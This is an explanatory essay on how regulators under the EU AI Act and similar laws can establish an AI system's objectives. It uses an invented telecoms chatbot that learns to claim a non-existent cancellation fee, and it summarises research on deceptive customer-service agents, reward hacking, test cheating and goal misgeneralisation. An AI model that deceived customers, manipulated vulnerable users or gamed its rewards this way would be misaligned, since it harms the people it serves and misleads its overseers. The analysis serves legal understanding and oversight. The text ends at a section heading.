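# How Regulators Can Establish an AI System's Objectives

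## What an AI system's objective can mean

Several laws on artificial intelligence (AI), including the European Union's AI Act, define an AI system partly by its "explicit or implicit objectives". An authority that enforces such a law may therefore have to establish a particular system's objectives. Lawyers have long done this for people and companies by reading correspondence, questioning witnesses and drawing inferences from conduct. It is harder for AI systems, because developers write little of a modern system's behaviour by hand. Most of it comes from training, an automatic process that adjusts the system until it does well on some numerical measure. A trained system can do things that neither its developer nor its user chose.

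The cancellation chatbot is an invented example. A telecoms company puts a chatbot on its website "to answer billing questions". The company trained it with a reward for every customer who does not cancel, and still trains it on live conversations. It has a standing instruction to be polite and accurate. After some months, the chatbot starts telling some customers who want to leave that they will owe a cancellation fee. There is no such fee, and nobody at the company asked the chatbot to say there was.

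### Four things the word can name

Someone who asks for this chatbot's objective could get four different answers, none of them silly.

| What "objective" may name | In the example | Where an enforcer would look |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose: the use the provider states | Answering billing questions | Website, sales material, technical documentation |
| Training objective: the score that training maximises | One point for each customer who does not cancel | Training code and records |
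| Instructions in use | Be polite and accurate | The text that precedes each conversation |
| Learned goal: the outcome around which the trained system's behaviour in fact revolves | Perhaps keeping the customer, by whatever reply works | Behaviour under varied conditions |

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat objectives as "internal" to the system and the intended purpose as "externally oriented". In their example, a company's virtual assistant has the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately and the intended purpose of helping a department with its work. An assistant that meets this objective also serves the purpose. But when a customer of the cancellation chatbot stays because of a false fee, the training score counts this as a success even though the chatbot has failed its stated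 purpose.

Rewards like this exist outside invented examples. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer-support agent whose training reward has the core p(0.3 + 0.7c), where p is precision, roughly the share of the agent's claims that hold up, and c is how fully the reply covers what the customer needed. If p is zero, the core is zero, however helpful the reply looks. The telecoms company's reward has no such term for truth. The customer-service chatbot in *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) is a closer commercial parallel. It earns a large positive reward when it gets a target piece of information out of a customer. Its designers also rewarded user satisfaction, but a customer who came for help would probably not guess that the chatbot was also rewarded for getting information from them.

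Instructions in use are the easiest of the four to read, but an enforcer cannot predict from them alone what a system will do. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a test of 18 language models as customer-service agents in eight fields, including subscription cancellation. The researchers first used a neutral question to check that each model could correctly state what the customer was entitled to. They then added a private business incentive to deny it, without mentioning lying. On average, the models made false claims in about a quarter of the scored cases. GPT-5.5 made none, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half, even though all the models had the same instructions and tools. When the researchers ordered the models to lie, the average rose to about 69%.

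Instructing a model to be honest also may not make it so. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win simulated sales and found more misrepresentation afterwards, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The rise was small in absolute terms, from 2.3% to 2.6% of sales pitches for one model. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a set of text games with built-in opportunities to cheat, instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The telecoms company's instruction to "be accurate" is therefore decent evidence of what the company wanted, but weak evidence of what the chatbot does.

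A learned goal, in the sense used here, is a pattern in a system's behaviour and does not imply a mind. When neither the provider nor the deployer wanted it, it is an unintended goal, which many sources call "emergent". That word can suggest that a machine has acquired a will of its own. In the note *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (Max Planck Law, 2024), Daria Kim argues against this idea. In Kim's view, a model's surprising outputs still follow from its data and the mathematics of its training, and legal analysis should look for the human causes, however dispersed. The definition of a learned goal used here is compatible with that view.

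### How training on a score produces a goal

The chatbot's training is a form of reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from rewards. It runs in a loop:

1. The chatbot holds a conversation. Its replies vary somewhat by chance, so similar customers get different answers.
2. The company's software checks whether the customer cancelled, and records 1 for staying and 0 for leaving.
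3. The training program adjusts the chatbot's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its replies, so that replies from rewarded conversations become more likely.
4. The loop starts again with the adjusted chatbot.

Nobody writes a goal into the chatbot at any step, and no step checks whether a reply was true. Suppose that 60 of every 100 wavering customers stay after an accurate answer, and 75 stay after hearing of a fee. Let p now be the share of wavering customers who hear of the fee. In the simplest model of such training, with just these two replies to choose from, the average push towards the fee reply is proportional to

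p(1 − p)(0.75 − 0.60).

The push is positive as long as the invented fee keeps more customers than the truth does. It is zero when p is zero, because training cannot strengthen a reply that the chatbot never gives. That is little protection, since language models sometimes make things up and one invented fee is enough to start the process. Even the support agent in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, with truth built into its reward, produced hallucinations (statements without support) in 8.6% of its text answers.

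It is also realistic that the chatbot in the example misleads only some customers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes chatbots trained on the approval of simulated users. Some learned to report failed bookings as successful, and others learned to single out the 2% of users who were open to manipulation. A regulator who samples a few dozen ordinary conversations could easily miss such a pattern.

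The goal a chatbot learns may differ from the score it was trained on. Many dispositions would have earned it the same rewards, such as settling the billing problem so that the customer has no reason to go, making departure look expensive, or dragging out the conversation until the customer gives up. The training record may not show which of these it learned. If it learned to make departure look expensive, it may go on citing the fee even to customers who are enraged by the claim and leave at once, which fails to serve even the training objective. The chatbot may also have no learned goal at all, and citing the fee may just be a bad verbal habit. One way to tell is to give it a customer who already knows that there is no fee, and see whether it finds another way of keeping that customer. If it changes its methods to pursue the same result, that is much better evidence of a goal than any single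 false statement.

### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training objective, or on a test, in a way the designers did not want. The invented fee is an example. The company wanted customers to stay because the service was good, but it measured how many stayed, and the chatbot raised that number by deceiving customers.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. They compare the proxy reward used in training with a true reward that captures what the designers care about. A proxy is "unhackable" if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. The company's proxy doesn't meet this condition. Switching from accurate replies to the fee reply raises the average proxy reward from 0.60 to 0.75. If the company would value an honestly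 kept customer at 1, a deceived one at −1 and a lost one at 0, the same switch lowers the average true reward from 0.60 to −0.75.

Their main result is that if every possible rule for choosing actions is allowed, including rules that involve chance, a proxy can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward gives the system nothing to learn from. The theorem covers all conceivable behaviour, including much that training would never reach, so it does not predict that any given chatbot will cheat. But nearly every useful reward is hackable in this sense, so an enforcer cannot treat a hackable reward as proof of carelessness. Whether the provider looked for the hack is more telling. A provider would now struggle to claim that the problem was unknown. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),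 reports that modern AI agents often cheat on the tests that check their work, sometimes against instructions.

Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure that can happen even when the score is right. A system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it in new conditions, where the system remains skilled. The standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is a game-playing agent rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but headed for the end of the level instead of the coin.

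The chatbot could fail in the same way. Suppose the company had repaired the reward, so that a conversation earned a point only if the customer stayed and a reviewer found every statement true, and that every customer during training had a contract with a real exit fee. Mentioning the fee to customers who wanted to leave was then true and effective. Later the company launches a tariff without a fee and stops training, and the chatbot keeps mentioning the fee. Customers on the new tariff hear the same falsehood as in the original example, but an investigator who checked the training records would find a sensible reward and no case in which a lie was rewarded.

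Writers on AI do not always separate reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and near relatives of reward hacking. The difference matters to an enforcer because the evidence is in different places. Reward hacking usually leaves a trace in the training objective and the logs. To identify goal misgeneralisation, an enforcer has to compare the conditions in which the system was trained with those in which it is used.

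An investigator should first rule out the possibility that the chatbot does not know about the new tariff. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this capability misgeneralisation, where a system acts incompetently in new conditions rather than competently pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) makes the same distinction by requiring, in its definition, that the system still be capable of what its designers intended. The investigator could ask the chatbot about the fee in a neutral setting, where no customer is trying to cancel. A wrong answer would suggest ignorance, but if the chatbot answers correctly there and still misinforms departing customers, that would suggest a goal, though not conclusively. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautioned that nobody at the time could show conclusively that the known examples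 involved the kind of learned goal attributed to them.

### Who answers for the system, and in what state of mind

The chatbot is not a legal person, so legal duties fall on the people and companies around it. *Article 3* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act distinguishes two main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The telecoms company is both. If it had bought a finished chatbot sold under a software firm's own name, the firm would be the provider and the telecoms company the deployer. The evidence would probably be split too, with the training records at the firm and the instructions and customer conversations at the telecoms company.

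Many offences and claims also require a mental element, a particular state of mind in the person responsible. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute drafted for the US states, has four levels. Applied to a manager at the telecoms company, they are:

- Purpose: it is the manager's conscious object that customers hear of a false fee.
- Knowledge: the manager is aware that the chatbot makes the claim, or is practically certain that it will.
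- Recklessness: the manager sees a substantial and unjustifiable risk of false claims and disregards it.
- Negligence: the manager does not see that risk, but should.

For recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires a gross departure from proper conduct. Proof of a higher level satisfies the lower ones, so a prosecutor who proves purpose has also proved negligence. The chatbot's learned goal is not one of the mental states the Code lists. Even conclusive proof that its behaviour is directed at deceiving customers would not establish that anyone at the company had that purpose, although it might help to show what somebody there knew or should have noticed.

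### Where an enforcer needs an objective

Whether a law applies can depend on whether a system has an objective. The AI Act's definition of an AI system requires explicit or implicit objectives, and the European Commission says implicit ones can be deduced from behaviour. This requirement is easy to meet. The chatbot's reward for customers who stay is an explicit objective, so the chatbot would meet the requirement even if it had never misled anyone.

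The objective matters more when deciding whether someone breached a duty. One of the AI Act's prohibitions covers manipulative or deceptive techniques. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists among the conditions that the techniques have "the objective or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The result can therefore depend on which of the four meanings of "objective" is used. Answering billing questions does not distort behaviour, and keeping customers is an ordinary commercial aim that a company can pursue honestly. Only the learned goal, if the evidence supports it, looks like an objective to distort. A regulator could rely on the effect instead, but the prohibition has further conditions, including significant harm, which a modest invented fee might not meet.

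Finally, an objective can affect how serious a breach was. Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Chapter XII*, fines for prohibited practices run up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The authority that sets a fine must consider, where appropriate, "the purpose of the AI system", any financial gain from the infringement, and whether the infringement was intentional or negligent. The telecoms company would point to its billing page and its instruction to be accurate. The authority would point to the reward and the subscriptions it saved. If an engineer had sent a manager a message reporting the false fee, and the manager had then left the reward unchanged, that message would probably count for more than either side's evidence.

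## How legal definitions of AI came to speak of objectives

The phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" is only a few years old. It grew out of a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies that agrees on common policy standards. The OECD adopted the original version of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in May 2019, as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is not binding, but legislators have borrowed from it freely. The 2019 text defined an AI system as a machine-based system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives".

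Under that wording, the cancellation chatbot's objectives are the ones people at the telecoms company gave it: a point for each customer who stays, and perhaps the instruction to be polite and accurate. If the chatbot has learned to keep customers by frightening them, frightening them is not one of its objectives in the legal sense, because no human defined it as one.

### How "human-defined" dropped out

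The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, also used the phrase "human-defined objectives". Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, traces how the wording changed during the negotiations. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed "human-defined" in late 2022, leaving "a given set of objectives". In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed "explicit or implicit objectives". The OECD adopted the same phrase on 8 November 2023, and the final Act of 2024 uses it too.

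The Parliament was almost five months ahead of the OECD, although it gave alignment with international organisations as a reason for its new definition. The OECD wanted its update to fit with the work under way in the EU and Japan, so the Parliament and the OECD probably influenced each other.

In a post explaining the change, the OECD cited a "scientific consensus" that objectives can be explicit or implicit. A developer can program them explicitly, but they can also be implicit in rules that a person wrote, or arise "when the system is capable of learning new objectives". The post gives the example of a self-driving system, which may have traffic rules but no representation of their purpose, which is to protect lives. Its other example is a language model such as ChatGPT, which acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through training on people's judgements of its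 answers.

The designers of the self-driving system wanted it to protect lives but did not write that aim into the code. The language model's designers may have had no such unstated intention. "Implicit" therefore covers both an intention that somebody had but did not encode and a goal that nobody intended. Evidence about the designers could establish the first, but an enforcer would have to study the system to establish the second.

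### Human origins and sub-objectives

The OECD went further in an explanatory memorandum of 2024. Its post *What is AI?* reproduces the main passages, which sort objectives into four kinds that can overlap:

- Explicit and human-defined: the developer encodes the objective, for example as a function to maximise. The chatbot's reward is of this kind.
- Implicit in rules: a driving system stops at red lights, and avoiding accidents is the unstated aim. The chatbot's instruction to be accurate similarly implies an aim of not misleading customers.
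- Implicit in training data: the system learns to emulate its data, and the engineer "may not know what objectives are implicit" there. Suppose the telecoms company had also trained the chatbot on transcripts from its most successful sales staff, some of whom bluffed about fees.
- Not fully known in advance: the system learns what people want by interacting with them, as a recommender system does with its users' tastes.

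Most unintended goals fit the third kind better than the last, because the third explicitly allows that an engineer may not know what the system has learned. For the last kind, the OECD describes systems that learn more about people's objectives in order to help them. That description doesn't fit a chatbot that learns, after release, which customers are easy to frighten, because it isn't learning from its interactions in order to help them.

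According to the memorandum, the setting and development of a system's objectives, even implicit ones, can always be traced back to a human who started the development process, though some systems can develop "implicit sub-objectives" and some set objectives for other systems. These statements are consistent if "traced back" refers to causes. Somebody at the telecoms company chose to reward retention, and without that choice the chatbot would not have learned to invent a fee, but that person may not have wanted or foreseen the fee. The memorandum therefore helps an enforcer find the people to question, but it is not evidence of what they intended.

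The term "sub-objective" also fits some failures better than others. Making departure look expensive can be a sub-objective of keeping customers, since it is a means to that end. But suppose the company has repaired the reward and the chatbot still cites an exit fee to customers whose new tariff has none. It is hard to call this a sub-objective, because it serves no goal that the repaired reward promoted. An enforcer would do better to argue that the objective was implicit in the training data, where every customer who was thinking of leaving had a fee to pay.

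The OECD deliberately left liability out of its definition. It says only that humans are ultimately responsible, and it leaves the liability rules to each jurisdiction. Lawmakers who copied the phrase therefore adopted a description of AI systems that does not establish who is liable for an implicit objective.

### The AI Act's own wording

Article 3(1) of the AI Act builds on the OECD's text. To count as an AI system, a machine-based system must have some autonomy by design, and it may also adapt after deployment. The system infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, and it does so "for explicit or implicit objectives".

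In this definition, the system has objectives and infers how to generate outputs for them. Recital 12, one of the introductory statements that courts use to interpret an EU law, similarly describes machine learning as learning from data "how to achieve certain objectives". Read literally, both passages describe a system whose objectives exist before it infers or learns how to achieve them. Neither expressly mentions a system that acquires a new goal, whereas the OECD's post does.

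Two other sentences in Recital 12 of the EU AI Act are more open. One contrasts "explicit defined objectives" with "implicit objectives", applying "defined" only to the explicit ones. The other allows a system's objectives to differ from its intended purpose in a specific context. That wording could cover an objective the provider never wanted, but it would also cover ordinary cases, such as the Commission's example of a virtual assistant.

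### Two paragraphs of the Commission's guidelines

The European Commission tried to explain the phrase in its guidelines on the definition, which it first published in February 2025 and issued in their present form that July as C(2025) 5053. Two paragraphs of the guidelines deal with objectives, and they suggest different interpretations.

Paragraph 24 begins by describing systems "designed to operate according to one or more objectives", which suggests that the provider chooses the objectives. Explicit objectives are goals that the developer encodes directly, for example as a cost function to minimise or a reward to accumulate. Implicit objectives are unstated goals that "may be deduced from the behaviour or underlying assumptions of the system". They may come from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment.

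This covers unintended goals, because a goal can arise from interaction without anyone having chosen it, or be deduced from behaviour without appearing in any document. If the cancellation chatbot has learned from thousands of live conversations that fear of a fee keeps customers from leaving, and if it switches to another deterrent when a customer knows there is no fee, paragraph 24 supports calling "keep the customer by whatever reply works" an implicit objective.

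Paragraph 25 distinguishes objectives from intended purpose. The Commission explains that objectives are "internal to the system" and refer to "the goals of the tasks to be performed and their results". Tasks to be performed are normally tasks that somebody has assigned. The virtual assistant example also suggests an assigned objective, since its maker would want accurate answers. On this reading, the telecoms company could argue that the chatbot's task was to answer billing questions, and that the invented fee was a failure at that task rather than an objective.

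The enforcer has the stronger argument. Paragraph 25 is meant to separate objectives from intended purpose, while paragraph 24 explains where implicit objectives come from. If only the goals of assigned tasks counted, it would be odd for paragraph 24 to mention goals that arise from interaction. The words "and their results" also support the enforcer's reading a little, because retaining customers is a result of the chatbot's conversations. And under paragraph 10, an element of the definition may be present in one phase of a system's life and absent from another, so it should not matter that the goal developed only after launch. Still, the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, and it might prefer the narrower reading.

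The guidelines use "internal" to distinguish a system's objectives from the outside context in which people use it, but the word could mislead an investigator into thinking that an objective must be found in the software's code or parameters. Paragraph 24 allows an objective to be deduced from behaviour, so under the Commission's approach investigators can use tests and conversation logs to establish it.

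By writing that objectives "may be deduced", the Commission allows an authority to infer them, but it gives no method for doing so. Nearly any behaviour is consistent with several goals, or with no goal at all. The guidelines do not specify how many conversations an authority should examine, which conditions it should vary, or how it should rule out the possibility that the chatbot has its facts wrong. They therefore do not help a court decide whether an authority's inference was a good one.

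### Old wording and new wording in other laws

As Trincado Castán notes, the US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 used the OECD's 2019 definition. The Act's definition is codified at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). Several texts from 2024 followed the OECD's revised definition, including the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law), California's Assembly Bill 2885 and Colorado's first AI Act. Colorado has since replaced its law with one whose definition does not mention objectives.

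| Text | Year | Objectives in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation, original version | 2019 | Human-defined |
| US National AI Initiative Act | 2020 | Human-defined |
| OECD recommendation, revised version | 2023 | Explicit or implicit |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Explicit or implicit |
| Council of Europe convention | 2024 | Explicit or implicit |
| California, Assembly Bill 2885 | 2024 | Explicit or implicit |
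| Colorado, first AI Act | 2024 | Explicit or implicit |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | 2026 | None |

A provider almost certainly could not escape a law with the older wording by showing that its system pursued a goal no human had defined. The 2019 definition requires that a system be able to make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. It does not require that all of the system's goals be human-defined, or that the system stick faithfully to the ones that are. The cancellation chatbot qualifies because a person wrote its reward, and a language model qualifies because people chose to train it to predict the next word.

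The hardest case for the older wording is probably a system that gets its instructions from another system. Suppose one AI agent breaks a job into parts and writes the instructions for a second agent. The second agent's immediate objective is then machine-defined, so a provider could argue that the agent falls outside the definition. The obvious reply is that people defined the training objective of the model behind the second agent, and that a person gave the first agent the job. A court would probably accept this reply, although that means reading "human-defined" as something close to "human-originated".

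So the older wording still covers systems with unintended goals, but it doesn't count those goals as "objectives". If a law borrowed the federal definition and required providers to disclose their systems' objectives, the telecoms company could list the chatbot's reward, leave out everything the chatbot had learned beyond that, and truthfully say it had disclosed every human-defined objective. With "explicit or implicit" in the definition, the omission would be much harder to defend, at least if the company knew how the chatbot behaved.

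### What the phrase decides

In the AI Act, the reference to objectives mainly helps to determine whether software is an AI system, and hence whether the Act can apply to it. A system does not breach the Act merely by having an objective, whether explicit or implicit. Even the ban on manipulation, which includes "the objective or the effect" of distorting behaviour among its conditions, requires considerably more.

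Meeting the Act's definition of an AI system often has few consequences. The European Commission expects that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. Its duties apply to particular practices and uses, such as high-risk systems in areas like employment, or systems whose users must be told they are dealing with a machine. Some of these duties do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments now in force move the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

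The objectives element of the AI Act's definition excludes few systems. In *The AI system Definition under the AI Act, a New Nomen Rosae?*, Rossi, Gennari and colleagues describe an attempt to apply the definition to robotic knee and ankle prostheses. Lawyers and bioengineers at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa spent about ten hours in workshops on it in the spring of 2025. They had no doubt that the prosthesis has objectives, because it has goals for the tasks it needs to perform. They had difficulty with autonomy and adaptiveness. The prosthesis depends on its wearer's movements but runs its lower levels of control without help, so its degree of autonomy depends on who is describing it. It can also adapt, by switching settings between level ground and stairs, without learning anything new.

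A clear objective is also not enough to bring software within the Act. One of the European Commission's examples of a system outside the definition is a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions with hand-written rules. The program's objective is clearly to win, but it is excluded because it applies predefined rules and does not learn from data.

Early references to the Court of Justice also suggest that the arguments will mostly be about matters other than a system's objectives. In one from November 2024, a Bulgarian telecoms company was suing a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer objected to its automated fee calculation. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports that the Sofia court sent 17 questions, including some on transparency and human review. EU Law Radar describes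 another reference, in which the first question was whether software that helps an expert write a report for a court counts as high-risk. An enforcer could resolve disputes like these largely by looking at how people use the software and what happens to those affected.

### The argument over the exclusions

Critics of the guidelines have said little about objectives and have mostly objected to the list of systems that the Commission places outside the definition. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, objected to the treatment of logistic regression, a long-established statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Under recital 12, a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables learning, reasoning or modelling. The Commission accepts that certain optimisation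 methods can infer, but says they do not go beyond basic data processing and that long use may be a sign of this. The ICCL calls that reasoning "bizarre", because the age of a method does not affect what it does.

It also found it strange that some simple prediction systems fall outside the definition "due to [their] performance", although the Commission concedes they may technically count as machine learning. Both passages remain in the July 2025 text. Rossi and colleagues, by contrast, thought the optimisation exclusion raised no problem of interpretation. They complained that the exclusion for basic data processing is circular, because it removes systems that do not use AI techniques from the definition of an AI system. But they thought the Commission's examples, such as ordinary spreadsheets and database filters, made the intended meaning reasonably clear.

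These exclusions matter for unintended goals, even though the word "objective" hardly appears in them. The ICCL gives the example of a regression model that helps decide who is eligible for public assistance. Such a model has an explicit training objective, usually to minimise its prediction errors, but it may also have learned to mark down applicants for a trait that nobody meant to count against them. If an authority accepted that the model's technique put it outside the Act, it would never examine what the model had learned to do. On the ICCL's reading, a model that makes decisions about people is covered by the Act. This seems more sensible, because the Act lists eligibility for public assistance among its high-risk areas.

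### Why legislators wanted a loose definition

The Commission's 2021 proposal had a tighter definition, which relied on a list of techniques. Trincado Castán records opposing objections to the list. Some critics said that it would cover almost any computer program because it included statistical and search methods. Others feared that a closed list would miss future techniques and tempt developers to switch to unlisted ones. During the negotiations, two digital rights groups, AlgorithmWatch and Access Now, argued that a system's impact on people matters, not the technology behind it. The final definition has no list of techniques.

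*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) defends the AI Act's choice to define AI systems by function. The Act does not define an "agent", meaning a system that carries out sequences of actions with little human involvement, and the paper treats the omission as deliberate. A functional definition does not need rewriting whenever the technology changes, and agents already satisfy every element of it. This is a real advantage, because commercial agents became common only after the main negotiations were over, and nobody had to amend Article 3(1) to cover them.

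A broad definition of AI adds fairly little cost for companies, although cost is the usual objection to it. Trincado Castán cites estimates that compliance would cost a company between about €5,000 and €400,000, though others dispute the figures, and a company pays most of that only if its system also falls into a regulated category. A definition that clearly covers both a prosthetic knee and a customer-service chatbot helps decide what a law covers. But it is of little use for deciding whether a particular chatbot's objective was to deceive, because the chatbot would meet the definition either way. The OECD itself expected that lawmakers might need additional criteria when they applied its definition in a specific context.

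Colorado's replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, defines the technology it regulates without referring to objectives. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. It covers "automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data and computes an output that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The main duties apply where that output materially influences a consequential decision in a listed field, such as lending, housing or employment. An enforcer therefore has to prove how the output affected the decision, but does not have to establish the system's objectives.

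One of the law's exceptions, however, does depend on purpose. It covers technology that converses with consumers to inform them or answer their questions, provided nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for use in consequential decisions and its acceptable-use policy forbids such use. Telecoms contracts are not a listed field, so the cancellation chatbot would be outside the law in any case. But suppose a lender put a similar chatbot on its website to answer questions about loans, and it learned on its own to talk certain applicants out of applying. The lender would point to its marketing, settings and usage policy, all of which describe a harmless source of information, and the chatbot might well remain exempt.

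## Intended purpose and the provider's own documents

Marketing and usage policies can also determine which AI Act rules cover a system. The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its intended purpose.

Article 3(12) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends for it, including the specific context and conditions of use, as specified in information the provider has supplied in certain documents. An investigator therefore doesn't have to find out what the provider's managers privately hoped for, and managers can't easily escape the documented purpose by claiming they had a different one in mind.

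Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. An example would be staff at the telecoms company asking the cancellation chatbot which customers could be trusted with credit.

Both definitions concern how a system is used, but a system can pursue an unintended goal even when people use it normally. A customer who asks the chatbot how to end a contract is using it much as the company intended, so the false fee doesn't result from misuse. Article 3(18) fits the problem better. It defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. By that measure, a chatbot that invents fees performs badly even if it keeps many customers.

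### Why classification depends on purpose

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product that needs a third-party safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. It can also have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. A system's statutory objectives help to make it an AI system, but they have no further role in this classification. *AI Agents Under EU Law* compares an agent that screens CVs, which is high-risk, with one that summarises meeting notes, which is not. The two can use the same technology and could easily share an objective, such as following the user's instructions accurately.

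The Act follows EU product safety law, in which a provider checks a product against the legal requirements before selling it (a "conformity assessment"). At that stage the provider knows what it is selling the system for, but may know little about how the system will behave after a year of use. If classification depended on learned goals, a provider might not find out which duties it had until it had already broken them. The disadvantage is that the provider writes most of the evidence and also has the most to gain from a low classification.

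The product route depends only partly on purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, specifies that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. But a component also counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, whatever the provider intended it for.

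### The documents that count

Article 3(12) lists the first three kinds of document below. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems add the fourth.

| Document | What it might show about the cancellation chatbot |
|---|---|
| Instructions for use, which a provider writes for deployers | Perhaps nothing, since the company built the chatbot for itself |
| Promotional or sales materials and statements | The website's promise to answer billing questions |
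| Technical documentation | The reward for customers who stay, if anyone wrote it down |
| Contracts, terms of service and usage policy | Which topics and decisions the company has ruled out |

Technical documentation is the most useful of these documents for finding a system's objective. Annex IV of the Act requires it to state, among other things, what the system is designed to optimise for. In the chatbot's case that is customer retention, which would appear in the same file as the stated purpose of answering billing questions.

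However, the Act requires this documentation only for high-risk systems. A provider that concludes its system is not high-risk need not produce the document that would best reveal the training objective. An authority might still find the reward in ordinary engineering records, but it could not rely on an Annex IV file existing.

Internal messages are not on the list. If an engineer wrote to a colleague that the billing chatbot was "really a retention tool", that message would be good evidence of what people at the company knew, but not obviously part of the information that defines the intended purpose.

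### What the draft guidelines add

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) discuss intended purpose in paragraphs 10 to 14. Paragraph 10 repeats the Act's definitions and adds that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe the intended use and the system's functions unambiguously, covering each context if there are several.

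Paragraph 12 goes furthest. If a provider presents its system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose will be "deemed to also encompass" high-risk uses, particularly those that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. The provider has to describe any limits clearly and consistently in all its materials.

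Whether a foreseeable use is part of the intended purpose depends on whether the provider has ruled it out. This is why foreseeable misuse falls outside the purpose in paragraph 10, while foreseeability helps to widen the purpose in paragraph 12. If a firm sells an assistant "for every task in your office" and never mentions recruitment, ranking job applicants is probably among its intended purposes. If the same firm excludes recruitment throughout its materials and shows only other uses, a customer who ranks applicants with it anyway is misusing it, even if the firm could have foreseen this.

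A provider could object that Article 3(12) refers to a use "as specified" in its documents, and that a use it never mentioned is not specified. This objection is weak where the sales material promotes the use without naming it. It is stronger where the provider has described its product only in general terms. The guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide the point.

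Paragraph 13 makes the provider responsible for the classification, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules. Under paragraph 14, other companies can take on a provider's duties if they change a system or its purpose.

Under paragraph 12, a system can have an intended purpose that nobody at the provider had in mind. But this deemed purpose is still a use that the provider's materials do not rule out. Capability tests could help show that a use was feasible and foreseeable, but evidence that the system has learned to deceive people has no obvious place in the analysis.

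The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December.

### When the rules apply

Providers have some time to prepare, because Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk rules. The main dates are now:

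| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

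Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. If an exempt system acquires an unintended goal through continued learning, its provider could argue that its design has not changed.

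### How medical-device law reads purpose

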